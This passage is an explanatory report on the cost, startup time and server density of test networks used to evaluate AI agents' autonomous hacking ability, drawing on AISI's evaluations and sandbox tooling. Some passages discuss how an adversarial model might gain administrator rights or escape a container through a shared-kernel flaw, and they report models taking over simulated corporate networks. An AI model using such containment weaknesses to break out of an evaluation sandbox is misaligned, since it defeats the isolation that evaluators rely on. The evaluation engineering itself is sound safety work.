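# Startup time, host density and cloud cost as limits on repeated AI intrusion trials

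## What is an AI intrusion trial, and what does it run on?

In an AI intrusion trial, an AI agent tries to break into a computer network that evaluators have set up for the test. The agent is a language model connected to software that lets it run commands, read the output and choose its next step, usually without human guidance. Evaluators want to know what the model could do for a criminal or a hostile state, preferably before its developer releases it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation within the British government, runs one of the better documented programmes of this kind.

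A single attempt is weak evidence of a model's ability, because the same model may succeed one time and fail the next. In spring 2026, AISI gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview ten attempts at one simulated corporate network. The model took over the whole network in three of them, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Each attempt needs a clean copy of the network, which takes time to start, memory to hold and money to keep running. These amounts depend largely on whether the network consists of containers or full virtual machines.

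A trial, or run, is a single attempt by one agent to break into one network. It begins from a clean start and ends when the agent succeeds, gives up or reaches a limit. A cyber range is a purpose-built network of several machines on which people or programs can try attacks safely. AISI describes its ranges as networks that experts build by hand, with hosts, services and weaknesses arranged so that one break-in leads to the next.

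### The life of a trial

AISI runs its evaluations with Inspect, an open-source framework it built, in which separate pieces of code correspond to the stages of a trial. The slow preparation comes first. According to AISI's *Sandboxes*, a guide for programmers, this stage runs once for each batch of trials that share a configuration. For containers, it means downloading or building images, the packaged file systems from which containers start. For virtual machines, somebody has to install and configure each operating system, then save a snapshot, a stored state from which copies can start later. In a typical procedure from NDG, a supplier of practice networks for IT courses, somebody activates the software licences on every machine, takes a snapshot labelled GOLDEN, and clones from that.

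Each trial then gets its own network, even when many trials share one configuration, so that they cannot interfere with each other (this is the default in AISI's user documentation, *Sandboxing*). A trial on a network that another model has already attacked partly measures that earlier model's work. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that one model built on progress a different model had already made, which saved it time and money.

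The agent must then wait until every service is ready, which typically takes seconds for containers and minutes for virtual machines. Machines in a Windows network must also start in order, because workstations need a working domain controller, the server that holds the organisation's accounts and checks its logins. An agent that starts too early attacks an incomplete network, so its failure reflects the startup script rather than the agent's ability.

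The agent works from an attack machine inside the test network. In AISI's *Cybench*, the Inspect version of a public set of hacking challenges, that machine runs Kali Linux, which comes with security tools. The model runs elsewhere, and Inspect stays outside the test network and passes in each command the model requests. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes this arrangement, which AISI adopted partly for security. AISI's ranges skip the first stage of a real intrusion and start after the attacker has gained a foothold.

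The agent continues until it succeeds, gives up or reaches a limit. Evaluators can cap the number of turns or messages, the elapsed time, the money spent, or the number of tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a limit of 2.5 million tokens for each self-contained task in the suite AISI uses to track progress, and up to 100 million for a run on a range.

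Inspect can limit both a trial's elapsed time and its working time, which excludes time spent waiting, for example for a busy model service to accept a request. AISI's *Setting Limits* warns that a trial can run much longer than its working limit and recommends setting both limits. Machine costs depend on elapsed time, because the network occupies its server even when the agent is idle.

Scoring can be simple. In a capture-the-flag (CTF) task, the evaluators hide a string of text, the flag, on a vulnerable machine, and the software checks whether the agent has returned it. On a range, evaluators usually want partial credit too. The attack on The Last Ones, AISI's name for the network that Mythos Preview attacked, has 32 steps, and the model completed 22 on average.

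After scoring, Inspect destroys the network. If somebody interrupts the program at the wrong moment, the machines can keep running after the trial, and on rented hardware they continue to cost money until someone removes them. AISI provides a separate clean-up command for that case.

### Containers and virtual machines

The kernel is the core of an operating system. It allocates processor time and memory, and gives other programs access to the disk and the network. A container is a group of processes that the kernel isolates from the rest, with its own view of files, users and network connections. It looks like a separate computer from inside, but all the containers on a machine share the host's kernel.

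A virtual machine is a simulated computer. The software that runs it, called a hypervisor, gives it a virtual processor, memory, disk and network card. A complete guest operating system with its own kernel boots on this virtual hardware. Some products, such as Proxmox's open-source platform, run virtual machines and Linux containers on the same server.

Containers need fewer computing resources than virtual machines because they share a kernel. Starting a container means starting a few processes, while each virtual machine needs its own kernel, background services and memory, much of which has nothing to do with the attack under study. Windows virtual machines may also need paid licences.

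Containers have two drawbacks compared with virtual machines. On a Linux server they can run only Linux software, because they share the server's kernel. They also isolate the agent less firmly, since a flaw in the shared kernel may let it escape to the host. In its documentation, AISI cautions evaluators against relying on a restricted user account inside a container to confine an adversarial model, because a capable one may obtain full administrator rights there. In a virtual machine, an agent that has taken over the guest's kernel must still get past the hypervisor to reach the host.

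### From a hidden flag to a corporate network

Most CTF tasks need little hardware. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk about the institute's test networks, Mahmoud Ghanem (2025) described the infrastructure as at most a handful of Docker containers. The network is flat, so every container can see every other and a quick scan reveals them all. A sample configuration in AISI's documentation has an attack container with one processor and half a gigabyte of memory and a victim container with one processor and one gigabyte, so an ordinary laptop could run several copies.

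An enterprise range imitates an organisation's internal network. It may have Windows domain controllers and workstations, Linux servers, firewalls that divide the network into segments, and monitoring software that raises an alarm when it detects an intruder. Ghanem also wanted information scattered around the network, such as a document on one machine that reveals the layout of another part, and false leads that waste the attacker's time. Much of the work in a real attack is tedious reconnaissance of this sort. Organisers of hacking competitions leave it out because players would find it boring, but Ghanem thought it was probably where the important bottlenecks are.

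AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours for The Last Ones. Its newer range, Zero Energy, is harder in a different way. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes it as an enterprise network that passed a security design review and has no deliberately planted route in, so the agent has to find an unintended weakness.

### Why AISI chose virtual machines

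AISI considered a design based on containers, which would have been cheaper. It would have used Kubernetes, software that runs containers across a cluster of servers, with an add-on such as Cilium to restrict which containers could connect to each other. Together they would have approximated firewalls and separate network segments.

Ghanem said AISI turned this down because it would still have been hard to host operating systems other than Linux and to have defenders monitor the network realistically. AISI instead installed a hypervisor on powerful bare-metal servers, which are physical machines with no cloud provider's virtualization layer underneath, and ran the ranges as virtual machines. An ordinary cloud machine is already a virtual machine, so the ranges would have had to run as virtual machines inside another one. This setup let AISI lay out the network in almost any way it liked and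 install unpatched commercial software fairly safely. Ghanem named Proxmox and Vagrant as the tools; Vagrant creates virtual machines from a configuration file.

The argument about Windows seems the stronger of the two. Corporate networks commonly depend on Active Directory, Microsoft's system of accounts and permissions, and attacking a Linux imitation of it would be a different exercise. The argument about monitoring was about plans, at least for the first year or so. When AISI tested Mythos Preview in April 2026, more than a year after the talk, its ranges still had no active defenders or defensive tooling, and an agent faced no penalty for setting off alerts. AISI was therefore paying for a substrate that could support such defences before it used them.

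Ghanem's argument was based on realism and control, and Ghanem gave no figures for startup time, memory or price. But Ghanem also said in the talk that AISI often has only a short time with a new model before release, and that it bet early on automated tests to learn as much as possible in that time. Slow, heavy networks leave less of that time for testing. AISI announced in October 2026 that it had recently changed the security of its evaluations, so its setup may now differ from the one described in the talk.

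### The choices in Inspect

Inspect does not commit an evaluator to either technology. It calls the environment in which an agent's commands run a sandbox, and a plug-in for each kind of sandbox handles the creation and destruction of machines. The main options, which come from the documentation and from AISI's *Inspect Extensions*, are these:

| Option | What the network consists of | Where it runs |
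|---|---|---|
| Docker | Containers | One machine |
| Kubernetes | Containers | A cluster of servers |
| Modal | Containers | Modal's cloud |
| Proxmox | Virtual machines | A server running Proxmox |
| Vagrant | Virtual machines | Any hypervisor that Vagrant supports |
| EC2 | Virtual machines | Amazon's cloud |

AISI recommends Docker as the easy way to start, Kubernetes for more complex environments that must scale with demand, and Proxmox for high-risk evaluations that need strong isolation. Its engineers wrote the Kubernetes, Proxmox and EC2 plug-ins. The Kubernetes plug-in, *inspect k8s sandbox*, is for running agents securely at scale, which in practice means running many containers at once.

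Moving a test from one row of the table to another takes work. The Docker, Kubernetes and Modal plug-ins accept the same standard container files, but Proxmox and Vagrant do not. An evaluator who wants virtual machines therefore has to rewrite the network description, though the rest of the test can stay the same. AISI's *Inspect Cyber*, an add-on for building hacking evaluations, keeps the task and its infrastructure in separate files, and AISI's *Project Structure* allows an evaluation to include configurations for several sandbox types. An evaluator can then run the same task on a light network of containers and a heavier one of virtual machines, as long as the task makes sense without Windows.

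### What one trial costs

The cost of a trial has a few parts, and one identity holds them together:

**cost per valid trial = (H × p + T + B) ÷ v**

H is the number of range-hours the trial uses, including startup and clean-up as well as the attack. One range-hour is one copy of the network running for one hour. p is the price of a range-hour, either as a cloud bill or as a share of the cost of a server the evaluator owns, plus any licences. T is the cost of the model's tokens. B is the trial's share of the cost of building and maintaining the range, and v is the fraction of runs that finish validly.

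The choice between containers and virtual machines mainly affects H, p and B. T depends heavily on the model. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months* reports that a 100-million-token run on a range cost AISI about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro.

B is easy to underestimate. Experts spent five months building Zero Energy (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours*). Such experts are scarce, Ghanem pointed out, because the people who know how to build a realistic corporate network are mostly busy defending real ones. The tests also need upkeep once they are built. A change in Kali Linux once made many evaluations impossible for any agent to solve. AISI's *Configuration Validation* cites this as a reason to run a known solution against every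 test automatically, so that developers notice a break before they need the test.

The divisor v accounts for runs that yield no usable result. A run that reaches its token limit is still valid, because Inspect scores it, nearly always as a failure, and that failure is information about the model. If the connection to the test network breaks, the run is invalid. Inspect marks it as an error, and the evaluator has to repeat it or do without. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests in AISI’s Most Challenging Cyber* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 11 of its 12 runs on Zero Energy before an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the last. With v at 11/12, each valid trial costs about 9 per cent more than each run started. The identity assumes that a broken run costs as much as a finished one, so it overstates the loss when runs break early.

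In a hypothetical example, a trial takes 10 range-hours at $5 each and uses $85 of tokens, and the range costs $200,000 to build and maintain. Spread over 1,000 runs, the range adds $200 to each, and with v at 11/12 a valid trial costs about $365. If the evaluators retire the range after 40 runs, it adds $5,000 to each, and a valid trial costs about $5,600, nearly all of it for building and maintaining the range.

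The full cost matters to an evaluator deciding whether to build a range. Once the range exists, the money for building it is already spent, and one more valid trial in this example costs about $147 in machines and tokens, plus any upkeep it adds.

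## How long does a test network take to start and to reset?

Starting a network and returning it to a clean state both add to a trial's range-hours. Published figures for this overhead run from a few milliseconds to a few hours. Part of the spread comes from the difference between containers and virtual machines. The rest arises because people time different things and call all of them startup. It helps to keep four times apart:

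- the first build, in which scripts turn bare operating systems into a configured network, once for each version of the network
- boot, from switching on one machine to a running operating system
- readiness, from switching on the network until every service that the attack depends on responds
- reset, from the end of one trial until a clean network is ready for the next

### Starting a container

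The container software doesn't have to boot a kernel, because the host's is already running. It starts by laying an empty writable layer over the read-only image, which gives the container a complete file system without copying one. It then isolates the container, limits the processor time and memory it can use, connects a virtual network card, and starts the first program. These steps usually take a second or less in total. Most of the remaining wait is for the program, since a database or web server has to load its configuration and data before it can accept connections.

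*UI-CUBE* (Cristescu, Talmacel and colleagues, 2025) reports that its containers are ready less than 20 seconds after launch. It tests agents that operate a computer through its screen, so each container holds an Ubuntu desktop, a browser and the application under test. Most CTF containers hold less. The team chose containers over virtual machines for speed and density, and argued that the tasks concern applications rather than the operating system.

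### Booting a virtual machine

A virtual machine boots through the same steps as a physical computer, but the hypervisor must first create its virtual processors, network cards and disks and set aside memory. *Aquifer* (2026), a paper on faster virtual machine startup in data centres, points out that every machine needs its own set of these, so a new machine cannot use those of one already running. Firmware then finds the virtual disk and loads a small program that loads the guest's kernel. The kernel detects its devices, mounts the disk and starts the background services, one of which obtains a network address.

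A small enough guest can start very quickly. A microVM, such as Amazon's Firecracker, is a virtual machine with most of the usual virtual hardware removed. *Nanvix* (2026), which presents an operating system for such machines, measured the time from a request to the reply from a tiny web server inside a new machine. Once Nanvix's shared components were running, the median time was 7 milliseconds, 6 to 10 times faster than systems that restore a snapshot. A full Nanvix start took about as long as a snapshot restore, and booting Linux from scratch took about a hundred times as long. These ratios imply roughly 40 to 70 milliseconds for a restore and several seconds for a boot. Network setup accounted for a noticeable part of the difference.

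These speeds are of little use to evaluators who use corporate ranges, because Firecracker does not run Windows and a server that returns 32 bytes is ready long before a domain controller would be.

Ordinary cloud machines are slower. *OpenStack and Google Cloud performance comparison in Infrastructure as a Service model* (2022) found that creating a machine took an average of 10.8 seconds with OpenStack, open-source software for running a private cloud, and 12.9 seconds on Google Cloud. The size of the machine made no difference. But a machine can exist before anybody can use it. *Exosphere* (2020), a paper about an interface for OpenStack clouds, timed each stage separately. With an older interface called Atmosphere, the machine existed after 1.6 minutes and answered a ping, the simplest network test, after 2.5 minutes. A usable login took 15 minutes, so a script that released an agent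 at the first ping would have started the trial more than 12 minutes too early.

### What a Windows domain adds

Whether a Windows domain is ready depends on several machines. The domain controller has to boot and load the Active Directory database. It usually also runs the name service (DNS), which the other machines use to find the controller, so a DNS fault can stop logins even when every machine is running.

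Each workstation and server joins the domain once, during the build. Joining requires a restart and creates an account for the computer, with a password that the computer later renews automatically. At every later boot, the computer uses this password to open a protected connection to the domain controller, then downloads the organisation's settings.

Networks with several domains also have to synchronise them. Ludus' *Game of Active Directory (GOAD)* explains how to build a widely used practice network of this kind with Ludus, a tool that sets up test networks on Proxmox. It warns that synchronisation can fail because of an unwanted DNS entry, which the user then has to remove by hand on the affected machine.

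Delays from scheduled jobs are easy to overlook. According to SpecterOps' *Of Course We Built a WSUS Ludus Lab* (2026), Windows computers that get their updates from a company server check it every 22 hours by default. The sample configuration shortens the interval to one hour. If an attack route depended on that check, an agent might wait most of a day under the default setting while the range kept using server time. The one-hour interval shortens the wait, but it also makes the attack faster than it would be on a real company's network.

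Linux networks can have the same delay. In *FOE-Dreamer*, Du and Kiekintveld (2026) trained an automated defender on a network of eight Linux virtual machines. Their attacker can gain administrator rights by rewriting a script that the system runs on a schedule and then waiting for the next run.

### The first build

Building a domain from scripts takes far longer than booting it. Ludus tells users to expect "a few hours" for Game of Active Directory. *Offensive lab environments without the suck*, by the security company TrustedSec, gives a build time of 60 minutes for an Active Directory attack lab. A smaller lab takes about 30 minutes "on decent hardware", according to Ludus' *goad dracarys*, unless a bug in older versions of Windows interrupts the installation. Updating the domain controller to fix the bug takes another 30 minutes or more. These round numbers are meant as a guide to waiting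 time, so they are reliable only to an order of magnitude.

Restarts account for some of this time. One of TrustedSec's scripts restarts the machines in turn, waiting for each to come back before it continues.

Evaluators build the test network only once, because later trials start from a snapshot. On Crate, the cyber range of the Swedish Defence Research Agency, operators can adjust the finished network by hand before they take the snapshot, according to *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026). *Perry* (2025), a system for experiments with decoys on networks of 20 to 50 hosts, likewise starts its hosts from saved snapshots.

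Starting from a finished copy saves a lot of time even for a small domain. In Black Hills Information Security's *Deploy an Active Directory Lab Within Minutes*, a domain controller, a server and an administrator's machine start from a ready template in "a few minutes". The tutorial describes the lab as ready once all three machines show a "Running" icon. Before starting an agent in the lab, an evaluator would want a stricter test, such as a successful login with a domain account.

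### Disk snapshots and linked clones

A disk snapshot freezes the contents of a virtual disk. The hypervisor writes all later changes to a separate layer, and it resets the machine by discarding that layer and booting from the frozen disk. A linked clone is a new machine that shares the original's frozen disk and has its own layer for changes. A full clone copies the whole disk.

Three benchmarks for agents on Apple's macOS show how much storage affects startup and reset times. *MacAgentBench* (Fu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compares its own method with those of the other two. macOSWorld restores a rented Mac from a cloud image, which takes about 15 minutes. macOSArena copies a 40-gigabyte disk for each machine and starts in about 5 minutes. In MacAgentBench, all the machines share one 52-gigabyte disk and store only their own changes, which cut startup from about 5 minutes with a full copy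 to less than 30 seconds. The 30 seconds include booting macOS, so most of the 5 minutes was spent copying the disk.

Qin, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *OSGym* that preparing a 24-gigabyte disk took 30 seconds as a full copy and 0.8 seconds as a copy-on-write clone. These times don't include booting the machine, which happens afterwards.

Copy-on-write saves about 29 seconds over a full copy in OSGym and roughly 4.5 minutes in MacAgentBench. OSGym's disk is less than half the size of MacAgentBench's, and its full copy ran at about 0.8 gigabytes a second, compared with about 0.2 calculated from MacAgentBench's figures. Copy-on-write therefore saves the most time when disks are large and storage is slow. An evaluator with fast drives saves less time but still saves disk space.

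### Memory snapshots

A memory snapshot also stores the contents of the machine's memory and the state of its processor. The machine resumes where it stopped, with its services already running, so it does not have to boot. This is attractive for a Windows domain, where services take time to start and depend on each other.

However, the hypervisor has to load the saved memory. *Readie* (2026), a paper on sandboxes for code that AI agents write, restored 50 snapshots containing different software and fitted a line to the restore times. A restore took 0.32 seconds plus 0.0031 seconds for each megabyte of memory. At that rate, a machine with 4 gigabytes of memory would take about 13 seconds. This is only a rough estimate for a full virtual machine, since the rate depends on the hardware and some systems load memory only as the guest needs it.

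Measured resets of whole networks took from 3 to 90 seconds. Du and Kiekintveld needed 35 to 90 seconds to restore eight Linux machines running on OpenStack with 4 gigabytes of memory each. *CyGIL* (2021), which describes an emulated network for training automated agents, reports 3 seconds for a simple scenario and 40 for a harder one. In *A Framework for Threats Analysis Using Software-Defined Networking* (2020), a system for studying malware restored three machines and saved the recorded traffic in about 5 seconds. A Windows domain would probably take longer than Du and Kiekintveld's machines, especially if it had to boot from disk snapshots.

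Resets also slow down when many machines share the same hardware. *Assembling a Cyber Range to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence / Machine Learning* (2022) describes tests of security products on about 2,000 virtual machines at once. Resets from memory snapshots were much faster than clean reloads from disk, because so many machines competed for the disk controllers. The management software ran at most 600 tasks at a time and queued the rest. Because resets were slow, the team checked that all the tests had finished before starting one. A reset time measured on one idle network may therefore greatly underestimate how long fifty copies take to reset together.

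### What can break when a domain is restored

After a restore from memory, a machine's clock can show the time of the snapshot until something corrects it. Windows domains use a login protocol called Kerberos, which by default rejects requests if the two machines' clocks differ by more than five minutes. If the domain controller corrects its clock and a workstation does not, logins between them can fail, and an agent that has stolen a valid password may be unable to use it. In the 2,000-machine range, clock synchronisation was the most troublesome network service. The Windows machines tried to reach time servers on the internet and could not, and heavy load made some clocks drift. The team had to correct for the errors when it scored the tests.

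Correcting the clocks can also cause problems. Kerberos gives each logged-in user a ticket that serves as proof of identity, normally for ten hours. If the intended attack is to steal an administrator's ticket from a server's memory, and evaluators restore a day-old memory snapshot and set the clocks right, the ticket will still be in memory but will have expired, making the range harder or impossible. User passwords can also expire, after 42 days under the default policy, which matters if evaluators keep a snapshot for the next model. To avoid these problems, evaluators can have a script log the users in again and renew any expired passwords after each restore, or they can keep the whole network's clocks at the snapshot date.

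Computers change their domain passwords every 30 days by default. If an evaluator rolls back one workstation to a time before its latest password change, its old password may no longer match the domain controller's record, and the workstation loses its connection to the domain. Restoring every machine to the same moment avoids this. Experiments that restore single hosts need more care. *Perry*'s automated defenders, for example, can return a compromised host to a clean snapshot during an attack.

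Restoring only one of two domain controllers from a snapshot can also disrupt replication between them. Controllers number their changes so that a partner can skip those it has already received. The restored controller may reuse old numbers for new changes, which its partner then ignores. Recent versions of Windows Server can detect such a rollback if the hypervisor supports the check, but restoring all the controllers together is simpler.

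Copies also duplicate identities. Several clones of one workstation on the same network need different names, addresses and internal identifiers. Complete copies of a network can keep the same internal names if nothing connects the copies. The cloud software that manages them still has to distinguish them, so Du and Kiekintveld gave each copy its own host names, subnet identifiers and security groups.

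Even a correct restore does not guarantee identical trials. Du and Kiekintveld's network has simulated employees who browse the web and transfer files. When one virtual machine lagged, the timing of these users' actions differed between copies of the network, and the same user profile produced different activity. Du and Kiekintveld think this contributed to the variation in their results. An evaluator could easily attribute such variation to the model.

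### How much of a trial is startup?

If S is the time spent on starting and resetting the network and R is the length of the run, then:

**startup's share of range time = S ÷ (S + R)**

With a 5-minute start and a 10-minute task, startup takes 5 of every 15 minutes, or a third. With a 30-minute reset and an intrusion that lasts 15.4 hours, it takes half an hour out of 15.9, or about 3 per cent. The slower network wastes a much smaller share of its time. The same calculation for the published systems gives:

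| System | Start or reset | Run | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-CUBE, simple tasks | up to 20 s | 10.7 s | up to 65% |
| UI-CUBE, complex tasks | up to 20 s | 149 s | up to 12% |
| FOE-Dreamer | 35–90 s | about 8 min | 7–16% |
| CyGIL, simple scenario | 3 s | about 30 s | 9% |
| CyGIL, harder scenario | 40 s | 20–30 min | 2–3% |
| Malware test network | 5 s | 5 min | 2% |

The run times for UI-CUBE come from human testers. Agents needed more steps than people did, so startup may take up a different share of their total time. Even so, a 20-second container start can take longer than the task itself if the task is short enough.

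Attacks on networks of several dozen machines fall between these examples and the 15.4-hour intrusion in length. *Incalmo* (2025) tested an attack system on simulated networks of 22 to 50 hosts, with a limit of 75 minutes per trial. Runs that captured every target typically took between 14 and 70 minutes. A hypothetical 5-minute reset would take up 26 per cent of the range time for a 14-minute run and 7 per cent for a 70-minute one.

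Starting or resetting a test network takes up at most a tenth of total range time if the run lasts at least nine times as long as the start or reset. A 20-second start needs a run of at least 3 minutes, a 5-minute start needs 45 minutes, and a 30-minute reset needs 4.5 hours.

Suppose an evaluator has five days with a model before its release, and a server with room for one copy of the network. That is enough time for 720 ten-minute trials if the network starts instantly, but only 480 if each trial needs a 5-minute start. For the 15.4-hour intrusion, seven complete trials fit with or without the 30-minute reset. The first build has to be finished before the five days begin, because a few hours of scripts and an unexpected DNS fault could leave time for only six of those trials.

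Evaluators can avoid some of the wait by starting networks in advance. Qin and colleagues start 128 virtual machines on each server before work begins, then reset and reuse them, because they found creating machines on demand too slow and fragile. An agent can then start at once, but the machines still take just as long to reset, and waiting machines occupy memory that other trials could use.

Startup time matters most for short tasks, for training that runs thousands of brief episodes, and for the people who build the range. A developer who changes one firewall rule may wait half an hour for a reset to run a two-minute check, and may do so many times a day. Fast startup is a weak reason to prefer containers for long intrusions, because cutting a 30-minute reset to 20 seconds would let the same server run only about 3 per cent more 15.4-hour trials.

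## How many copies of a test network fit on one server?

For long intrusions, the better reason to prefer containers is that many more of them fit on a server. Ten runs of a 15.4-hour attack take more than six days one after another, but less than a day if ten copies of the network run at once. The evaluator then needs enough hardware for ten copies. How many fit on one server usually depends on its memory.

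### Why memory usually runs out first

Processor time is easy to share because the hypervisor gives it to whichever machine has work to do, and most machines in a test network have little. The agent works on one or two hosts at a time and spends part of each turn waiting for the model's next command. Memory is harder to share because a virtual machine normally keeps what it has used until it shuts down. An idle file server can therefore take up as much memory as a busy one, and much of that memory may hold cached files that nobody will read again.

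Qin and colleagues ran desktop virtual machines on two cloud servers with 96 processor cores each. The server with 192 GB of memory held 36 machines, and the one with 768 GB held 128. Memory seems to have limited the number on both servers, because memory per machine was similar, at 5.3 and 6 GB, while cores per machine fell from 2.7 to 0.75.

When Qin and colleagues used small servers with only one or a few machines on each, almost every machine ran short of processor time. Putting the same machines on fewer, larger servers relieved the shortage without adding cores, because the machines were rarely busy at the same time. In a cyber range, the machines may be busy at the same time if every trial starts together, because all the hosts boot at once. Starting the trials a few minutes apart avoids most of this overlap.

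### A formula and an example

An evaluator can estimate the number of copies with one division:

**copies = usable memory ÷ (hosts per network × memory per host)**

The result needs rounding down because each trial uses a whole network. Usable memory is what remains after the evaluator sets some aside for the server's operating system, the hypervisor and a safety margin. Qin and colleagues' software does not start another machine if less than 10 per cent of the server's memory, or less than 8 GB, is free. On a 512 GB server, a 10 per cent reserve leaves about 460 GB.

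Suppose the network has 15 hosts. If each is a virtual machine with 6 GB of memory, one copy needs 90 GB and the server can hold 5. If each is a container with 0.5 GB, one copy needs 7.5 GB and the server can hold 61.

The 6 GB and 0.5 GB figures are illustrative, and changing either one changes the number of copies. With 4 GB per virtual machine the server holds 7 copies, and with 8 GB it holds 3. With 1 GB per container, the amount AISI's sample configuration gives the victim, it holds 30 copies instead of 61.

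The attack machine also needs memory. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) tested AI attackers on several networks, with and without an AI defender. On the commercial platform CYBER RANGES, they added two Kali Linux machines to each network, one for the attacker and one for the defender, each with two virtual processors, 8 GB of memory and a 41 GB disk. Adding one such machine to each copy in the example raises the virtual machine network's memory use to 98 GB per copy, so the server holds 4 copies instead of 5. The container network drops from 61 copies to 29, because the attack machine needs more memory than the network's 15 containers combined.

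### Reported densities

Three systems for testing or training agents that operate a computer through its screen give figures to set beside these assumptions. In each of them, one copy is a single machine:

| System | What each copy is | Server memory | Copies | Server memory per copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-CUBE | Container with a Linux desktop and browser | 16 GB | about 15 | 1.1 GB |
| OSGym | Desktop virtual machine | 192 GB | 36 | 5.3 GB |
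| OSGym | Desktop virtual machine | 768 GB | 128 | 6 GB |
| MacAgentBench | macOS virtual machine | 64 GB | up to 7 | 9.1 GB |

Cristescu and colleagues fit a desktop and a browser into about 1 GB, so 0.5 GB seems reasonable for a small Linux service without a screen. It would be too little for a large database or most monitoring software. The 6 GB assumption matches the limit Qin and colleagues set for each machine in OSGym.

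Calculating from memory alone overestimates how many machines MacAgentBench runs on one server. Fu and colleagues give each machine 4 GB, so seven machines use 28 GB, less than half of the server's memory. With a 10 per cent reserve, the formula would allow 14. The paper does not explain the limit of seven, but processor cores could account for it. Each machine has four, so seven machines would nearly fill a server with about 32 cores if the machines did not share them.

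Large-memory servers also appear to be good value, based on the OSGym figures. Each machine cost $2.10 a day on the 192 GB server and $0.78 on a 768 GB server with the same number of cores. Multiplying by the number of machines gives about $76 and $100 a day for the whole server. The larger server therefore cost about a third more but held 3.6 times as many machines. Qin and colleagues cut the cost to $0.23 per machine on a third server with an older processor. It held 128 machines, the same number as the 768 GB server, so the saving came from a cheaper server rather than higher density.

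### Larger networks or more trials

At 6 GB each, the example server can hold 76 virtual machines. The evaluator can divide them into many small networks or a few large ones:

| Hosts per network | Copies with virtual machines (6 GB each) | Copies with containers (0.5 GB each) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38 | 460 |
| 5 | 15 | 184 |
| 15 | 5 | 61 |
| 30 | 2 | 30 |
| 50 | 1 | 18 |

This trade-off arises in practice because the networks in MHBench, an open-source collection that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues used, range from 2 to 30 hosts. In the earlier example of five days with a model before its release, one copy had time for seven runs of 15.4 hours each. Two copies of a 30-host network would give 14 results, and five copies of a 15-host network would give 35.

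Large networks also waste memory when each server holds only whole copies. Two copies of the 30-host network use 360 GB and leave 100 GB idle. Two such servers hold four copies, although their combined memory is enough for five. The evaluator could fit the fifth by splitting it across both servers, but this adds another connection that can fail or slow down.

### Other limits

Containers save so much memory that the server may run out of processor capacity first. On a server with 96 cores, 61 copies of the 15-host network would get about 1.6 cores each. That is probably enough while agents read files and try passwords over the network, but not if several agents steal password hashes (scrambled versions of passwords) and try to crack them on their attack machines, since cracking can occupy every available core for hours. The evaluator can cap each network's processor use to protect the others,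 but a low cap slows the cracking.

Disk space is a problem mainly for virtual machines. With 41 GB disks, as on the Kali machines above, five full copies of a 15-host network need about 3 TB. Copy-on-write clones need much less. Qin and colleagues' 128 machines would have needed 3.1 TB as full copies but took up 366 GB as clones, and Fu and colleagues cut the disk space per machine from 52 GB to about 1 GB. The saving lasts only while the guests write little. Each of Qin and colleagues' machines appears to have a 24 GB disk, and if many of these disks start to fill, the physical disk runs out of space and machines in unrelated trials can fail together.

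Disk speed is harder to conserve. All the copies read and write through the same drives, and Qin and colleagues found that their file system gradually slowed under sustained use by many machines. Their software can restart idle servers every 48 hours to restore the speed, but a server that runs overlapping 15-hour intrusions may never be idle.

Network addresses can also run out, usually because of a default setting. Docker gives each virtual network its own range of addresses, and its default configuration has room for only about 30 networks on one machine. If each copy of the test network has three segments, the evaluator reaches that limit at about ten copies, long before 61. The evaluator can fix this by configuring a larger address pool.

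The server's kernel also has limits. It often keeps a table of network connections, and an agent that scans every port on 15 hosts makes nearly a million connection attempts. If these fill the table, the kernel drops new connections from every network that shares it. An agent in another trial then gets no response from services and may reasonably conclude that a firewall is blocking it. Qin and colleagues had to raise several such limits, including those on connection tracking and open files, to run 128 machines on a server. The default values caused failures without any error message.

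### Fitting more copies on a server

The simplest way to fit more copies is memory overcommitment, which means allocating the guests more memory in total than the server has. This works as long as they don't all use their full allocation at once. Qin and colleagues did this on a small scale, running 36 machines that could in theory use 6 GB each, or 216 GB in total, on a server with 192 GB. A sixth copy of the 15-host network would also overcommit the 512 GB server, bringing the total to 540 GB. Some hypervisors can also recover unused memory with a balloon driver, a program that claims spare memory inside the guest so that the host can use it elsewhere.

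If the guests do need all their allotted memory, the host moves some of it to disk, which is far slower. When that disk space also runs out, a Linux host kills a process to free memory. That process may be an entire virtual machine, so the test network could lose its domain controller in the middle of an agent's attack.

Page sharing saves memory by finding identical blocks in different guests and keeping only one copy. If a guest changes a shared block, the host gives it a private copy again. This works well for cloned networks because they start with the same operating systems and programs. But searching for duplicates uses processor time, and the saving shrinks as the trials go on and the guests diverge. A server that seemed to have plenty of memory at the start can therefore run short of it hours into an attack. Page sharing is also a security risk, because writing to a shared block takes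 slightly longer than writing to a private one, and a program can use the delay to infer what another machine has in memory. Some operators switch page sharing off for this reason.

Using lighter guests is less risky. An evaluator can run Windows servers without a graphical desktop, or use virtual machines only where the attack needs them. If 5 of the 15 hosts are Windows virtual machines with 6 GB each and the other 10 are Linux containers with 0.5 GB each, one copy needs 35 GB and the server can hold 13 copies instead of 5.

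The disadvantage of the mixed network is that containers respond differently to some attacks. On a 30-host MHBench network, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues' agent tried to gain administrator rights by exploiting a known flaw in the Linux kernel's OverlayFS file system. The machines had the patch, so the attempt failed and the agent guessed the password instead. In a container, the same exploit would have run against the kernel of the server that hosts all the trials. If that kernel had lacked the patch, the agent might have broken out of the test.

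MicroVMs reduce the hypervisor's overhead to a few megabytes per machine. They save little memory when the guest needs several gigabytes for its own operating system and programs. Firecracker does not run Windows, so microVMs could replace only the Linux hosts in a corporate range.

### When a crowded server changes the result

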